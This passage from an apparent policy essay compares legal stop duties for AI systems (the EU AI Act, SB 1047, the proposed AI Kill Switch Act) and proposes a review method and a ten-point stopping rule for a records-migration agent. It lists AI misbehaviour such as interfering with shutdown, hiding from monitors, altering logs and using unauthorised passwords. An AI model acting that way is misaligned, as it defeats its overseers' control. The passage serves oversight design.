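The EU AI Act creates two stopping duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending. The provider, usually the developer, must build in a way to halt the system "in a safe state". The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.

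The deployer's duty resembles a default stop because it applies once there is reason to suspect a risk, even without proof of harm. But the deployer decides whether there is such a reason, and may know little about the system beyond what the provider has disclosed. No public authority is allowed to operate the stop button. The Act also does not require the deployer to consider what harm suspending the system might cause.

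Neither duty applies yet to most high-risk systems. The European Parliament adopted amendments in June 2026 that postponed the main deadline. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, it moved by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and some systems have until August 2028. The human-oversight duties did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendments as more cosmetic than real. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), also gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect.

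Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model. It can fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if they refuse. This power covers whether a model is on the market, but not how to halt an agent in the middle of a task.

Mills (2026) points out in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that a company takes on the provider's duties when it repurposes another firm's AI system for a high-risk use. Perez warns that this can move responsibility to a company less able to stop the system. The records agent probably does not count as high-risk, so its owner would need its own rule anyway.

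California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed on 29 September 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, including training in progress and any derived models under their control. Developers would also have had to state the conditions for a shutdown in advance and take into account the risk that it could disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, that acknowledges a shutdown can do harm.

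**The AI Kill Switch Act.** No American AI law gives an official the power to halt a running system, and the order against Fable 5 relied on export controls. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give that power to the Secretary of Homeland Security. It would cover commercial AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

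When writing the detailed requirements, the secretary would have to consider milder measures, such as slowing the system or moving its users to an earlier version, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. SB 1047 instead required the developer to consider disruption. The developer is more likely than the secretary to know who depends on its model, but it also has a financial reason to exaggerate the harm of a shutdown.

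The secretary could order a stop only after a listed incident. The list includes unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of damage, interfering with a shutdown, and hiding from a monitor. The last two could happen before anyone gets hurt. The company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Defying the order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

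Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, but it would probably not have covered that breach. The bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors would have to reintroduce it, though by then Lieu will be in the House Democratic leadership.

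### How to review a rule

As with Washington State's police chases, records of interventions alone can't show whether a rule works. A company also needs to log each decision to let an agent run, the reason for it, and what happened afterwards. It should log near misses too, where an agent almost caused harm and something other than the rule prevented it. The unexplained halt of many of OpenAI's agents on 12 July would have been a near miss if it had happened before the breach.

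Reviewers can then sort each case into one of these groups:

- **Timely stop:** the misbehaviour was real, and someone stopped it when the rule required.
- **Late stop:** the misbehaviour was real, and the stop came after that moment.
- **Unused stop:** the misbehaviour was real, and nobody used a stop that would have worked.
- **Missing stop:** the misbehaviour was real, and no stop would have worked.
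- **Needless stop:** the alarm was false, and someone stopped the agent.
- **Correct decision to continue:** the alarm was false, and the agent kept running.

A needless stop may still have been a good decision given what the overseer knew, so the count of needless stops measures the rule rather than the overseer. Reviewers should also examine some runs that raised no alarm, because otherwise they will never find misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

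The groups need precise definitions before anyone starts counting. Perez measured how well two coders agreed on what had stopped each system, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.23 in the first trial, then rose to 0.56 and 0.77 as he wrote explicit rules for the cases they had disagreed on. Even with those rules, the two language models that coded the full set disagreed in 273 of 972 incidents about whether a stop had been available or merely possible. A company can ask two people to classify the same cases separately, then clarify the definitions where their answers differ.

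Suppose a company used to decide case by case whether to pause a misbehaving AI system, but now pauses it by default. It compares the six months before the change with the six months after. The figures are invented, and each needless pause costs $1,000.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| All stops and pauses | 12 | 30 |
| Needless ones | 6 | 21 |
| Late or unused stops | 4 | 1 |
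| Harm from misbehaviour | $210,000 | $60,000 |
| Harm plus needless pauses, per 1,000 runs | $108,000 | $27,000 |

The total cost per 1,000 runs fell by three-quarters, even though the share of needless pauses rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Total cost is the better measure, but managers who look only at the share of needless pauses might scrap the rule.

The improvement could still be luck. If a single incident caused $150,000 of the earlier harm, leaving it out reduces the earlier cost to $33,000 per 1,000 runs, only slightly above the later figure. The fall in late or unused stops from 4 to 1 is also weak evidence, since chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable about once in 11 tries. An updated model or a new monitor could also explain part of the change. The company could separate these causes by introducing the rule for a randomly chosen half of its agents first and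 comparing the two halves over the same months.

Serious misbehaviour may be too rare for even a year of records to settle the question, but drills can supply some of the missing evidence. The company can stage a harmless fault without warning and measure how long someone takes to notice it, decide what to do and halt the agent. A drill can also show whether the person on call knows where the stop button is.

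### A rule for the records agent

The rule below combines a short list of grave cases with a default pause. Waiting ten minutes for the check does little harm if the database has already blocked changes to the billing files. If one password gives access to everything and the agent can still reach those files, it may do $2,000 of damage a minute. Even if only 8 per cent of alarms are real, the average harm per alarm reaches the $1,000 cost of a pause in about six minutes, before the check is finished. In that case, the company should pause the agent before checking.

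**Stopping rule for the customer-records agent**

1. **Block.** The agent may change only customer records. If it tries to change anything else, the database blocks that kind of change and alerts the employee on call. The migration continues.
2. **Check.** The employee has ten minutes to show that the job requires the change. A written instruction or confirmation from the billing manager is enough. The agent's own explanation is not.
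3. **Pause by default.** If ten minutes pass without that proof, the employee pauses the agent. If nobody answers the alert within two minutes, software that the agent cannot alter pauses it.
4. **Pause before checking** if the database cannot block the change separately.
5. **Cut off all access immediately** if the agent tries to delete the only copy of a record, changes its logs or controls, uses a password that nobody gave it, or keeps working after a pause.
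6. **Authority.** Any employee may pause the agent, or cut it off in the cases in point 5, without asking permission. The company does not punish honest mistakes. Only the head of operations or a named deputy may restart the agent.
7. **Method.** To pause the agent, ask it to finish its current record and revoke its password ten seconds later. Then copy its logs, cancel its queued jobs and hold any invoices based on files it changed.
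8. **Time limit.** Within two hours, the head of operations either ends the pause or records a reason for continuing it.
9. **Restart.** Before a restart after real misbehaviour, someone must find the cause, confirm that the database now refuses the forbidden change, and test the alarm. The agent then moves 800 records, and staff check them all before it continues.
10. **Review.** The employee on call logs every alarm, stop, near miss and decision to let the agent run. Operations and billing staff review the log each month and run a drill every three months. They revise the rule after any late or unused stop, or if needless pauses cost more than the harm that the rule prevents.
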